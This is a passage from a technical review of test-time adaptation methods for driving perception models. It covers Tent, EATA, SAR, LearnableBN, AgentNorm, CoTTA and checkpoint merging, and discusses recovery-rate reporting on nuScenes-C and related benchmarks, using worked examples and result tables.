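| DistillDrive | 0.22 m | 0.04 m | 18.2% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.20 m | 0.03 m | 15.0% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.02 m | 0.02 m | 94.8% |

Adaptation reduced L2 error by 2 centimetres for CoIRL-AD and 69 centimetres for ST-P3, but CoIRL-AD contributes almost three times as much to the mean recovery rate. Without CoIRL-AD, the mean is 24.7%. The median of all six planners is 28.0%, which is a fairer summary of how much adaptation helped a typical planner. In the test that combined motion blur with position and heading errors, CoIRL-AD's L2 error rounded to 0.63 metres on the clean, corrupted and adapted runs. Its recovery rate was still 42.5% because the rate is calculated from the unrounded errors, which differed slightly.

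The same problem affects the NAVSIM results, where P²-TTA's mean PDMS recovery over seven planners is 9.3%. One of them, DriveVLA-W0, lost only 1 point to the noise and regained 0.3, for a recovery rate of 30%. The mean of the other six is about 5.9%. Pooling the points across all seven planners gives a similar rate of 5.5%, since they lost 61.3 points in total and regained 3.4. The pooled rate gives more weight to the planners that lost the most points, so it should be reported alongside the individual results.

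Fang and colleagues also leave out any planner that did not get worse under corruption, because its recovery rate would have a zero or negative denominator. As a result, the average can't show whether adaptation harmed those planners.

Even for a single planner, the recovery rate depends on the scoring convention. With Fang and colleagues' full method, SparseDrive's collision recovery under severe Gaussian noise is 45.5% in their main table and 27.3% in their ablation table, which compares versions of the method with parts removed. The collision rate falls from 1.30% to 0.85% in the main table, which uses endpoint scoring, and from about 0.41% to 0.32% in the ablation table. The L2 recovery rates are nearly identical, at 26.5% and 26.7%, even though the collision recovery rates differ.

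Averaging over time horizons also hides differences between them. In the per-horizon results in Fang and colleagues' supplement, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 3.07% to 1.95% at 3 seconds but rose from 0.08% to 0.10% at 1 second. The increase is only about one more colliding plan, but a collision one second ahead leaves the least time to correct the plan.

### What to report

A study should at least report the clean, corrupted and adapted scores, along with the scoring convention and the number of frames or routes. Readers can then calculate the recovery rate and see whether it is based on a large or tiny difference in scores.

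The study should also run the adaptation on clean images. Part of an apparent recovery may be a general improvement unrelated to corruption, and a method that runs all the time must not make the model worse in good weather. Across five planners, Fang and colleagues' method lowered L2 error on clean images by an average of 1.9% and the collision rate by 3.4%. They did not include CoIRL-AD in this test, so it is unclear whether its 2-centimetre gain was related to the noise.

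Researchers should also report results for each corruption separately, and include repeated runs with their spread. Fang and colleagues average three runs with different random seeds, but their tables don't show how much the runs differed. Repeating the adaptation also doesn't capture differences between trained copies of a model. In *NAVSIM*, three copies of the TransFuser planner, trained with different seeds, had PDMS values from 83.3 to 84.4. That range is wider than the gain from adaptation for any of Fang and colleagues' seven planners. When several configurations are available for Bench2Drive, Fang and colleagues report the one with the highest driving score after adaptation, which favours lucky results. Researchers should choose the configuration on different routes from those used for the reported score.

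A study should also count the cases that adaptation made worse. UniAD produced 14 fewer colliding plans after adaptation, which could mean that adaptation fixed 14 and caused none, or fixed 40 and caused 26. Fang and colleagues plot the change in L2 error for each scenario under severe noise, and the error increased in some scenarios. They also find that larger initial errors tended to shrink more, but this is partly because the reduction is calculated from the initial error. A table of collisions fixed and collisions caused would be more useful for judging safety.

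## Adapting the normalisation layers

A batch-normalisation layer normalises its inputs using a mean and variance stored during training. A method can recompute these statistics from the corrupted images without a loss function or gradients. It can also adjust the layer's scale and shift by gradient descent on a loss that needs no labels. This second approach has worked well on image classifiers, but it has sometimes made detectors perform far worse than they do without adaptation.

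### Recomputing the statistics

A channel is one of the layer's feature maps and might, for example, respond to vertical edges. During training, the layer normalises each channel using its mean and variance across all positions in all images in a batch, and keeps a running average of both. After training, it uses the stored averages instead, so the output for one image doesn't depend on the other images in its batch.

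Suppose a channel had a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 on clear images, and fog changes these to 2.6 and 0.5. In the fog, a van produces a response of 3.1 and the background produces 2.6. With the clear-image statistics, the layer outputs (3.1 − 2.0) / 1.0 = 1.1 for the van and 0.6 for the background, a contrast of 0.5. With statistics recomputed in the fog, it outputs 1.0 and 0, a contrast of 1.0. If the van's response was also one standard deviation above the background's in clear weather, the later layers now receive the contrast they were trained on.

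Dividing by 0.5 instead of 1.0 doubles the van's contrast, but it also doubles any noise in the channel, so it adds no information. It helps because it returns the values to the range in which the later layers work properly.

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7% by recomputing its normalisation statistics from all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) also reported large gains from this technique.

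The gain depends on how the model was trained. Schneider and colleagues also tested ResNeXt-101, a larger classifier, and scored it by dividing its error by that of an older network, AlexNet. Recomputing the statistics lowered this relative error from 66.6% to 56.7% for a version trained only on ImageNet. For a version first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the error hardly changed (51.7% to 51.6%), and for a still larger one it rose from 45.7% to 47.3%. Recomputing the statistics may therefore help less in a driving model whose image network was heavily pre-trained.

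### Small batches and similar frames

A car can't wait for 50,000 foggy images. With few images, the new statistics are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues blend them with the stored ones:

mean = [N × source mean + n × test mean] / (N + n),

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of test images, and N sets how many images' worth of trust the stored values get. With N = 16 and a single foggy image, the channel in the example gets a mean of 2.04 and a standard deviation of 0.98, and the van's contrast rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. With 16 foggy images it reaches 0.63.

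Such small corrections still helped, perhaps because every layer applies one. Adapting to one image at a time lowered ResNet-50's relative error from 76.7% to 71.4%. Without the stored statistics (N = 0), the adapted model needed about eight images to match the unadapted one. Schneider and colleagues recommend an N between 8 and 128 when fewer than 32 images are available.

A nuScenes frame has six camera images, and each contributes thousands of positions to the average, but these values are not independent. If a lorry fills the front view, its features shift the mean towards their own values, and the layer then subtracts part of the lorry's features. Adding earlier frames helps less than their number suggests, because a car that waits behind the lorry for ten seconds collects 20 frames of almost the same scene. A running average over them still reflects the lorry after it has driven off.

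Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, tested these conditions on ImageNet-C at severity 5. They used Tent, which recomputes the statistics and updates the scale and shift. When they sorted the images by class, the accuracy of a batch-normalised ResNet-50 fell from 18.0% without adaptation to 2.1% with Tent. When images came one at a time, it fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Mixing 15 corruptions in one stream gave 2.3%, because statistics averaged over foggy and noisy images suit neither.

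### Layers with nothing to replace

*Layer normalisation*, the usual choice in transformers, computes a mean and variance from each input's features during both training and use, so it has no stored statistics to replace. *Group normalisation* also computes its statistics from one image at a time, over groups of channels.

These layers already cancel some of the damage. The earlier inputs of 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If fog halves every value and adds 2, the inputs become 3, 4 and 5, and the output is unchanged. But if fog halves only the last value, the inputs become 2, 4 and 3, and the output is −1.22, 1.22 and 0. The middle feature is now the strongest, and recomputing the mean cannot restore the original order.

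In Schneider and colleagues' tests, ResNet-50 with group normalisation had a relative error of 72.4%. That was better than ordinary batch normalisation (76.7%) but much worse than batch normalisation with recomputed statistics (62.2%).

Many driving models contain both batch and layer normalisation. BEVFormer, a detector that merges several camera views into one top-down map, processes images with a batch-normalised ResNet-101 and passes the result to a transformer that uses layer normalisation. Recomputing batch statistics affects only the ResNet, so the transformer's normalisation layers can be adapted only through their learned scales and shifts.

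### Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced the method that most later work starts from. Tent discards the stored statistics. On each batch, it

1. computes a new mean and variance in every normalisation layer while making its predictions,
2. calculates the entropy of those predictions, and
3. takes one gradient step on the scales and shifts to reduce it.

The predictions come before the gradient step, so the step affects only the next batch.

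The justification for minimising entropy is empirical. On corrupted images, confident predictions were more often correct, and stronger corruption raised both the entropy and the error. Across ImageNet-C, recomputing the normalisation statistics alone gave an error of 49.9%, which Tent lowered to 44.0%. Updating all the parameters instead never improved on the unadapted model.

For a driving task, Wang and colleagues also trained a segmentation model on images from the video game GTA and tested it on Cityscapes, a set of real street scenes. Its mIoU was 28.8% without adaptation, 31.4% with new statistics and 35.8% with Tent. The test covered the general shift from game to real images, without added fog or noise, and Tent made its updates before the final predictions instead of during a drive.

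Tent can also make a model less accurate when the test images differ greatly from the training images. A model trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised the error rate to 79.8%.

A model can reduce the entropy loss to zero by giving every image the same confident answer. Wang and colleagues rely on the batch to prevent this, since one set of scales and shifts has to work for many different images. The hundreds or thousands of predictions a detector makes from a single frame are a poor substitute for a large batch, because most of them are empty candidate boxes.

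### Why low scores go lower

Entropy minimisation pushed the foggy van's score up from 0.55 but would have pushed it down from 0.45. The entropy formula shows why. Let z, the logit, be the number that goes into the sigmoid function, so that the score is q = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Differentiating the entropy H(q) gives

dH/dq = log[(1 − q) / q] = −z.

The derivative of the score is dq/dz = q(1 − q). By the chain rule,

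dH/dz = −z q(1 − q).

Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so if it could adjust the logit directly, the step would be

Δz = η z q(1 − q).

Since q(1 − q) is always positive, the step has the same sign as the logit z, which is positive when the score is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. Entropy minimisation therefore raises scores above 0.5 and lowers scores below it, regardless of what is in the image.

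Suppose fog has cut a real pedestrian's score q from 0.8 to 0.4. The logit z is −0.41 and the step is −0.097η, which lowers the score further and makes the detector more likely to miss the pedestrian. The steps grow with the magnitude of z q(1 − q), which peaks at more than twice its initial value when the score has fallen to about 0.18. After that the steps shrink, but they keep lowering the score, so the detector becomes even less likely to report the pedestrian.

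Scores above 0.5 can also fall, because all candidates share the same scales and shifts. Suppose a pedestrian scores 0.6, 20 empty boxes score 0.3 each, and one shift parameter adds equally to all 21 logits. The pedestrian contributes +0.10η to the step and the empty boxes contribute −3.56η in total, so the pedestrian's score falls along with the others.

Image classifiers are less exposed to this because they normally use softmax, which makes the class probabilities add up to 1. With softmax, the step for class k is proportional to pₖ(log pₖ + H), where pₖ is the class's probability and H is the entropy, so a class gains if its probability exceeds e⁻ᴴ. If "pedestrian" has a probability of 0.4 and six other classes have 0.1 each, the entropy is 1.75 and the threshold is 0.17, so the pedestrian class gains. Tent's successes on ImageNet are therefore little evidence of how it will perform on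 detectors that give each object its own yes-or-no score.

In *Agent-Wise Test-Time Normalization for Camera-Based Cooperative Perception with Corrupted Collaborators*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that minimising entropy could drive detection scores either down or up. They tested a detector that combines features from several vehicles, with severity-5 fog on the cameras of every vehicle except the one doing the detecting. They kept the stored normalisation statistics and minimised the entropy of all candidate boxes whose score exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the many low scores fell until no box exceeded it, and average precision dropped from 37.25% to 1.59%. With a threshold of 0.5, every box in the loss was in the range where minimising entropy raises the score. The model ended up reporting an average of 12,208 boxes per frame with scores above 0.5, and its average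 precision was 0.17%.

All twelve runs at the lower threshold collapsed. These runs covered fog, motion blur and excess brightness, at two learning rates. Wang and colleagues used only one random seed and did not test the filters and resets that other researchers had developed for classifiers, so they don't claim that every gradient method would fail.

### Filters, anchors and resets

Two of those remedies come from EATA, a method that Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) built on Tent in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*. They found that adapting on the most uncertain images could make a classifier worse, so EATA skips any image whose entropy E exceeds a threshold E₀. It weights the others by exp(E₀ − E), which favours confident predictions. For 1,000 classes, the usual threshold is 40% of the maximum entropy, or 2.76. An image with entropy 0.76 counts 7.4 times as much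 as one just under the threshold.

EATA also skips images whose predictions closely resemble the running average of its predictions for the images it has already used. This mainly saves computation, and on a drive it could skip many frames.

The filter would only partly protect the pedestrian in the fog. For yes-or-no scores, a threshold of 40% of the maximum entropy keeps only those below 0.08 or above 0.92. This removes the pedestrian, scored at 0.4, from the loss, but it keeps hundreds of boxes that the model is confident are empty, and these still push the shared parameters towards lower scores.

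EATA's other remedy is a penalty on changes to important parameters:

penalty = Σ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²,

where θᵢ⁰ is the source value of parameter i and ωᵢ its importance, estimated from the squared gradients of the loss on ordinary images. If two parameters have importances of 10 and 0.1 and both move by 0.1, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.001. The aim is to keep the model accurate on clear images after it has adapted to corrupted ones.

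Computing the importance values requires images from normal conditions, but not labels. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), a later version of the work, computes them once, before adaptation starts, using the model's own predictions as labels. *RDumb* (2023) criticises EATA's official code for using clean ImageNet validation images for this, because a test-time method should have no access to the training distribution. A carmaker could easily compute the values before delivery, but someone who has only the released weights would need to find suitable images.

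SAR, from Niu and colleagues' 2023 paper, addresses a collapse they observed even in models without batch normalisation. On images with severe noise, the gradient suddenly grew very large and then fell almost to zero. By then the model was assigning every image to the same class. SAR keeps the entropy filter but changes the update. It first moves the parameters a short distance (0.05) in the direction that raises the entropy fastest, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient from the original position. This favours regions where the loss is flat, so that a bad gradient does less harm.

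SAR also restores the original scales and shifts when a running average of the entropy falls below a set limit. A collapsed model is confident about everything, so its entropy is close to zero and the gradient is too small for further adaptation to correct it. On a vision transformer (ViT) tested on snow with the images sorted by class, this recovery rule raised accuracy from 19.7% to 49.1%. In a driving detector, the limit would have to be set carefully, since a clear view of an empty road could also produce very low entropy.

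The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 when images arrive one at a time. Each cell gives the average over 15 corruptions, then the result for fog.

| Model | Unadapted | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch norm | 18.0%, 24.4% | 0.1%, 0.2% | 0.1%, 0.1% | not reported |
| ResNet-50, group norm | 30.6%, 33.6% | 21.5%, 1.4% | 36.5%, 41.6% | 34.5%, 25.7% |
| ViT-Base, layer norm | 29.9%, 47.2% | 47.7%, 66.4% | 46.6%, 60.0% | 56.3%, 68.1% |

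The type of normalisation matters more here than the choice of method. All three methods helped the transformer, both on average and in fog, while both methods tested with batch normalisation failed. With group normalisation, SAR was better than no adaptation on average but eight points worse in fog. EATA did best on the model with group normalisation, though it had the advantage of using 2,000 ordinary images to calculate its importance values.

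In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) later looked for signs of collapse inside the model and found that, under severe shifts, its features began to favour particular classes early in the process. Their extension, SAR², keeps a running average of the features for each class and penalises both this bias and any growing correlation between features. Like the rest of this work, it was tested on images with one label each, which limits its relevance to driving.

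### A learned mixture for BEVFormer

Liao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Batch Normalization with Test-Time Adaptation for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving*, use gradients to decide how far to trust the new statistics. Their method, LearnableBN, gives each batch-normalisation layer m a mixing parameter φₘ:

mean = (1 − φₘ) × historical mean + φₘ × current mean,

with the same rule for the variance. At the start φₘ is 0.00001, so the layer relies almost entirely on the historical values. The gradient changes only these parameters and leaves the learned weights, scales and shifts alone. After each step, the layers recompute their statistics with the new φₘ, so the current frame benefits as well as the next one.

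The loss combines entropy with a term for the boxes, since entropy applies only to class scores. This term takes all pairs of candidate boxes that overlap by more than a threshold, assumes that each pair describes the same object, and computes

box loss = average of (1 − IoU) over these pairs,

where the IoU is now the overlap of two boxes divided by their combined volume. The loss falls as the boxes agree more closely. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Five identical boxes two metres to the left of a pedestrian have a loss of zero, and a pedestrian with no box at all doesn't enter the calculation.

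LearnableBN also adapts in two stages, with a learning rate ten times higher in the second. It accepts a frame only if the difference between the two stages' predictions is among the smallest 10% seen so far.

Liao and colleagues tested BEVFormer on nuScenes-C, one frame at a time. They cite Kong's lidar dataset, but their six corruptions and three severities match Xie's camera version. The table gives the nuScenes detection score, averaged over the severities. AdaBN and ReviseBN, which comes from *Revisiting Batch Normalization*, adjust only the normalisation statistics.

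| Corruption | Unadapted | AdaBN | ReviseBN | Tent | LearnableBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | 32.1% | 7.7% | 26.3% | 20.7% | 36.7% |
| Fog | 48.0% | 13.3% | 41.8% | 33.0% | 48.2% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 12.8% | 35.6% | 21.6% | 39.4% |

(For Tent, these are averages of the published scores at each severity. The paper's own average for motion blur, 28.2%, doesn't match them.)

The paper's headline figure, a maximum improvement of about 10%, is the ten-percentage-point rise in score under the most severe motion blur, from 23.3% to 33.3%. The average gain over all six corruptions was 2.4 points. The gain was 0.2 points in fog, and LearnableBN was slightly worse than no adaptation on overly bright images (48.4% against 49.1%).

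In tests with parts of the method removed, using entropy alone to adjust only the mixing parameters still lowered the score by 1.7 points in fog and 3.3 in excess brightness, although it raised the score by 3.8 in motion blur. Adding the box loss reversed the drop in fog, and the two-stage filter removed about two-thirds of the drop that remained in excess brightness.

Liao and colleagues attribute Tent's failure to overconfidence in its first predictions, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Tent helped Sparse4D, which also has a ResNet-101 image network. It raised Sparse4D's score in motion blur from 35.6% to 39.1%, close to LearnableBN's 40.4%. On MonoFlex, a single-camera detector, recomputing the statistics alone raised the average precision for pedestrians from 4.1% to 8.5% over 12 corruptions. Tent reached 8.8% and LearnableBN 11.3%, although Liao and colleagues took the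 competing methods' results from an earlier paper instead of running those methods themselves.

### Separate statistics for each vehicle

In *cooperative perception*, a vehicle combines its own features with those from cameras on other vehicles or at the roadside, so it can detect objects it can't see itself. Wang and colleagues, whose entropy updates had collapsed, studied what happens when only those other cameras are degraded.

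Their main detector, AttFuse, had an average precision of 38.3% with the receiving vehicle's cameras alone and 56.8% with collaborators whose camera images were clean. They count a box as correct if its IoU with the real object is at least 0.5. With severe fog on the collaborators' cameras, average precision fell to 37.3%, which is lower than with no collaborators.

The usual way to recompute statistics pools the images of all vehicles. In the earlier example, suppose the receiving vehicle's channel still has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and a foggy collaborator has 2.6 and 0.5. With equal shares, the pooled mean is 2.3 and the variance is

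(1.0² + 0.5²) / 2 + 0.3² = 0.715,

which gives a standard deviation of 0.85. The foggy van's contrast rises to 0.59 instead of 1.0, and the clear view is now off-centre by about a third of a standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues measured this side effect by pooling the statistics and then detecting objects using only the receiving vehicle's features. The vehicle's precision fell from 38.3% to between 31.6% and 34.7%, depending on the corruption, even though its own cameras were clean.

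AgentNorm normalises each collaborator's features with statistics from that collaborator's current frame, and the receiving vehicle's features with the stored statistics. It has no parameters to learn and carries nothing over between frames. In fog, it raised AttFuse's precision to 52.0%, compared with 40.7% for pooled statistics. Across four detectors in fog and motion blur, AgentNorm beat pooling by 5.5 to 12.9 points. In excess brightness, each approach was more precise on two of the four detectors.

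AgentNorm didn't work for occlusion, where a black rectangle covered half of each image. It did worse than no adaptation on three of the four detectors. Rescaling can't restore the missing part of an image, just as it can't restore lost frames.

These tests used simulated drives. On DAIR-V2X-C, which consists of real recordings with artificial corruptions added, AgentNorm was better than pooling in all ten settings. But the detector was very weak, with a precision of 10.8% on clean images, and Wang and colleagues treat the result as a check on the direction of the effect, not its size.

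The test most relevant to a car driving alone put fog on every vehicle, including the receiving one. Without adaptation, precision fell to 0.7%. Giving the receiving vehicle and its collaborators their own statistics raised it to 41.7%, and pooling the statistics did equally well because the shift was the same for every vehicle in this test. Each vehicle had just four cameras and used only the current frame.

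### Choosing between statistics and gradients

Replacing stored statistics with those of a single frame greatly improved AttFuse but severely degraded BEVFormer, even in the mildest fog (from 49.1% to 13.9% with AdaBN). The difference may arise because developers often freeze the batch-normalisation statistics of a pre-trained image network while they train the detector, so the detector's later layers never learn to handle statistics that change from frame to frame. Neither paper tests this explanation.

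A simple way to check in advance whether a model is a good candidate for recomputed statistics is to recompute them on clean images and see whether its precision holds. When AttFuse's receiving vehicle used its own clean frame, its precision changed only from 38.3% to 38.1%. For a model that fails this check, it is safer to use a blend that stays close to the stored values, or not to adapt at all.

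The position of the adapted layers also matters. In AttFuse, applying AgentNorm to the image network alone gave almost the full benefit in fog. Applying it only to the later layers, which process the view from above, lowered precision from 37.3% to 31.4%, because the image network had already distorted the features those layers received.

In models that use only layer normalisation, the layers can either be updated with gradients or left unchanged. SAR has better results than plain Tent on ImageNet-C, but developers should check how each method changes a detector's confidence scores before using either. If most of the predictions in the loss are empty boxes with scores below 0.5, minimising entropy will also lower the scores of real objects. Filtering out whole images doesn't solve this, because the imbalance between empty boxes and real objects occurs within each frame. A loss based on the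 car's observed motion, or on the entropy of the planner's candidate paths, avoids counting empty boxes but has other problems.

Batch size limits both approaches. With about eight or more varied images, new statistics can be used alone. With fewer, blending is the safer default. Six simultaneous views of one street shouldn't count as six varied images. Averaging over earlier frames adds data but makes the result depend on where the car has just been. For AttFuse in fog, a running average did slightly worse than the current frame alone (51.1% against 52.0%).

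Wang and colleagues found that always using the new statistics was more accurate than switching to them only when the images looked abnormal. Their detector for shifts in the first layer triggered on only 5% of the collaborators' frames under severe motion blur, and most of the gain disappeared. Using the new statistics all the time did no harm on clean images for the two models they checked.

Adapting the statistics also takes less time and memory than gradient updates. AgentNorm added 2.3 milliseconds to an average of 254 milliseconds per frame and used no extra memory. Gradient updates have to store the results of every layer for a backward pass, and the Tent-style method needed up to 20.2 gigabytes, compared with 3.6 for the unadapted model. Gradient updates look faster in image classification, where Niu and colleagues processed 50,000 images in 110 seconds with Tent and 115 with SAR.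 But those were small photographs, and a driving model processes several large camera images per frame.

A backward pass typically takes about twice as long as a forward pass. If a model needs 200 milliseconds to produce its plan, one adapted frame takes about 600 milliseconds, longer than the half-second between frames at nuScenes' usual rate. Since Tent's update affects only later predictions, the car can act on the plan first and run the backward pass afterwards, but it would still have to skip the update on some frames. LearnableBN is harder to fit into this schedule because it recomputes the statistics for the current frame after its gradient steps. Liao and colleagues don't report how long that takes.

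## Learning from pseudo-labels and merged checkpoints

In self-training, a detector learns box positions as well as scores from pseudo-labels. On severely corrupted nuScenes images, Yang and colleagues raised SparseDrive's mean average precision from 17.5% to 23.3% by self-training with merged checkpoints, which combine saved copies of the model's weights. Tent lowered it to 16.5%.

### One round of self-training

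On each new frame, a typical teacher–student method

1. runs the teacher, which predicts boxes with classes and confidence scores,
2. drops the boxes that score below a threshold,
3. trains the student on the same frame, using the remaining boxes as labels, and
4. moves the teacher's weights a small distance towards the student's.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and the teacher detects two cars with scores of 0.93 and 0.81, a cyclist with 0.64, and the van, whose score fog has lowered to 0.55. The student learns only from the first three. If the student places a car half a metre from the teacher's box, the loss includes that distance, and the gradient step reduces it.

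The van gets no label. An ordinary detection loss treats every unlabeled region as background, so it trains the student to lower the van's score further. Some methods avoid this by excluding boxes with intermediate scores from the loss.

If the teacher and student had the same weights and received the same image, their boxes would be identical and the student would learn nothing about position. Their boxes differ usefully partly because the averaging makes the teacher's steadier, and partly because the two models receive different versions of the image. For example, the student might receive a cropped or recoloured copy and have to reproduce what the teacher detected in the original.

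The threshold is hard to set. Fog lowers most scores, so a value that works in clear weather is too high in fog and may leave the student with almost nothing to learn from. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would bring back the van, but also any false boxes that score between 0.5 and 0.6.

### How long the teacher remembers

The decay rate α determines how quickly the teacher follows the student. If fog sets in and the student's weights move to new values and stay there, the teacher will have covered 1 − αⁿ of the distance to them after n updates. The table assumes one update per frame and two frames per second.

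| α | Updates to cover half the distance | Time | Share covered in a 40-frame scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 1.6 seconds | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 34 seconds | 33% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 5.8 minutes | 4% |

With α at 0.999, the teacher hardly changes during a nuScenes scene, so its labels are practically the source model's. A few seconds of bad updates can't spoil the labels, but the labels don't improve either. With α at 0.8, the value Fang and colleagues chose, ten bad updates in a row would make up 89% of the teacher. A high α suits a long drive in steady conditions and a low α suits a short or changeable one, but the length and conditions of a drive aren't known in advance.

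### CoTTA and its successors

Much of this work builds on CoTTA (2022). *D3CTTA* (Zhao et al., 2025), a paper on lidar segmentation, still calls it the seminal work on continual adaptation. CoTTA adds two things to the teacher and student.

The first is an averaged label. When the source model is unsure about an image, the teacher predicts on several altered copies, such as mirrored and resized ones, and CoTTA averages the results. If the teacher gives a pixel probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.7 of being road across three copies, the label is 0.6. Averaging reduces errors that depend on the scale or orientation of the image, but it can't remove errors caused by the fog, because every copy contains the same fog.

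The second is random restoration. After each update, CoTTA resets a small random share of the student's weights to their source values. At 1% per update, about a third of the weights have been reset at least once after 40 frames, and half after 69. The student can still adapt, but it has to keep relearning part of the adaptation, so an error that appears only briefly tends to fade.

Over ten passes through ACDC's images, CoTTA raised the average mIoU of a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes from 56.7% to 58.6%. Tent got worse from pass to pass and averaged 52.3%. CoTTA's gain of 1.9 points is small, but it was measured on real images, while nearly all of the detection results rely on simulated corruptions such as fog.

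CoTTA's record on 3D detection is mixed, at least with lidar. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, a detector trained on nuScenes and tested on KITTI had an average precision of 17.9% without adaptation and 47.6% with CoTTA. On KITTI-C, where the same kind of detector was tested on corrupted lidar data from a familiar dataset, the mean was 54.7% with or without CoTTA. The unadapted detector had far more room for improvement in the first test, and a change of dataset also changes car sizes and laser-point spacing in the same way in every frame.

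### Why checkpoints can be averaged

The teacher is already an average of earlier checkpoints, but a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so there is no general reason to expect the average to work. For example, two detectors trained from different random initialisations might both recognise vans, one through channel 7 and the other through channel 12. Averaging their weights would halve the strength of each van channel and mix it with whatever that channel did in the other model, so the resulting detector would probably be useless.

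Checkpoints that come from one source model by small updates mostly avoid this, because channel 7 keeps its role in all of them. Researchers describe this property as *linear mode connectivity*. For two checkpoints A and B and any λ between 0 and 1,

loss[(1 − λ)A + λB] ≈ (1 − λ) loss[A] + λ loss[B].

This is an empirical pattern and may fail if the checkpoints differ too much. Even if it holds exactly, its benefit is limited. If checkpoints A and B have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, the model halfway between them has a loss of 0.4, which is worse than A alone. Merging is still useful when the method can't tell which checkpoint is better.

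Averaging two models can also give a lower loss than either model if they lie on opposite sides of a minimum of the loss. Suppose the loss is (w − 1)² and two checkpoints have w = 0.8 and w = 1.2. Each has a loss of 0.04, but their average, w = 1, has a loss of 0. Successive updates on noisy pseudo-labels may well scatter the weights around a good value like this.

### How MOS weights its checkpoints

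An ordinary teacher weights checkpoints only by age, so near-copies of one model can dominate it. *MOS* (Chen et al., 2024), a method for lidar detectors, instead keeps a small buffer of K checkpoints and weights them anew for every batch of test data.

They run all K checkpoints on the batch and fill a K × K matrix S, where

Sᵢⱼ = similarity of the outputs of i and j × similarity of their features.

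The weight of checkpoint i is then the sum of row i of S⁻¹, divided by the sum of all entries of S⁻¹. Inverting the matrix reduces the weight of checkpoints that duplicate one another. Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and C has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. A and B then get weights of 26% each and C gets 49%, instead of a third each.

However, the matrix measures only how different the checkpoints are, not how accurate they are. C would get almost half the weight whether it was the only checkpoint that had adapted to the snow or the only one that had collapsed. MOS therefore relies on most of the checkpoints in its buffer being sound.

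The other drawback is that, with five checkpoints in the buffer, the car has to load and run five versions of the detector before it can produce a pseudo-label.

### How CodeMerge avoids the extra passes

CodeMerge replaces those repeated runs with stored summaries. For each batch, Yang and colleagues run the unchanged source model once, take the features from its second-to-last stage, and multiply them by a fixed random matrix that shrinks them to 1,024 numbers. They store this *fingerprint* with the checkpoint the student reached on that batch. The method later chooses checkpoints by comparing only these fingerprints.

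It does so with the *ridge leverage score*,

sᵢ = zᵢᵀ (ZᵀZ / K + λI)⁻¹ zᵢ,

where zᵢ is the fingerprint of checkpoint i, Z is the matrix of all stored fingerprints, K is 5, the number of checkpoints to merge, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. A fingerprint scores high if few of the others point in the same direction.

Suppose each fingerprint has only two numbers, and the car has stored four from frames of open road, each (1, 0), and one from a frame of a tunnel, (0, 1). Then ZᵀZ / 5 is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.8 and 0.2. With λ = 0.1, each road checkpoint scores 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 and the tunnel checkpoint scores 1 / 0.3 = 3.33. CodeMerge divides the selected scores by their sum to get the merging weights. If all five checkpoints are selected, the tunnel checkpoint gets 43% and each road checkpoint gets 14%.

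Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the score. For a linear output layer with squared loss and a ridge penalty, the matrix in the brackets is proportional to the loss's second derivative, or curvature. A high score then marks a direction that earlier data have barely constrained. The derivation covers only that simple layer, so only measurements support the link for a full detector. *Codebook-Guided Model Merging for Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the conference poster from the same group, compares the differences between pairs of fingerprints with the differences between the corresponding weights. The correlations were between 0.82 and 0.90 in four tests, two with SparseDrive and two with a lidar detector.

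A fingerprint describes how the source model represents the images a checkpoint learned from, and does not measure the checkpoint itself. The formula also does not include the current frame, whereas MOS recomputes its weights for each batch. If the car leaves the tunnel, the tunnel checkpoint keeps its high score until the car has stored enough similar frames to make tunnels less unusual. A frame that is unusual because the camera failed would also score high.

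Before merging, CodeMerge compares each parameter's sign across the selected checkpoints and sets the values whose sign differs from the majority to zero. For example, if three checkpoints have merging weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a parameter's values in them are 0.04, 0.06 and −0.02, the majority is positive and the merged value is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.038. A plain weighted average would be 0.034. The rule mainly affects parameters close to zero, because small updates rarely change the sign of the others.

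The merged model produces the pseudo-labels that the student trains on. According to Yang and colleagues, this training updates only SparseDrive's 3D box regression head.

### Detection results on nuScenes-C

The table gives SparseDrive's mAP at the highest severity of each corruption, as reported in Yang and colleagues' preprint. The means are calculated from the table's rows.

| Corruption | Unadapted | Tent | MOS | CodeMerge |
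|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 14.7% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 27.6% |
| Colour quantisation | 20.2% | 14.2% | 25.6% | 27.4% |
| Low light | 13.9% | 12.7% | 17.3% | 20.6% |
| Excess brightness | 33.0% | 25.6% | 36.0% | 36.9% |
| Snow | 9.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 18.3% |
| Fog | 31.6% | 29.6% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Camera crash | 7.9% | 7.2% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
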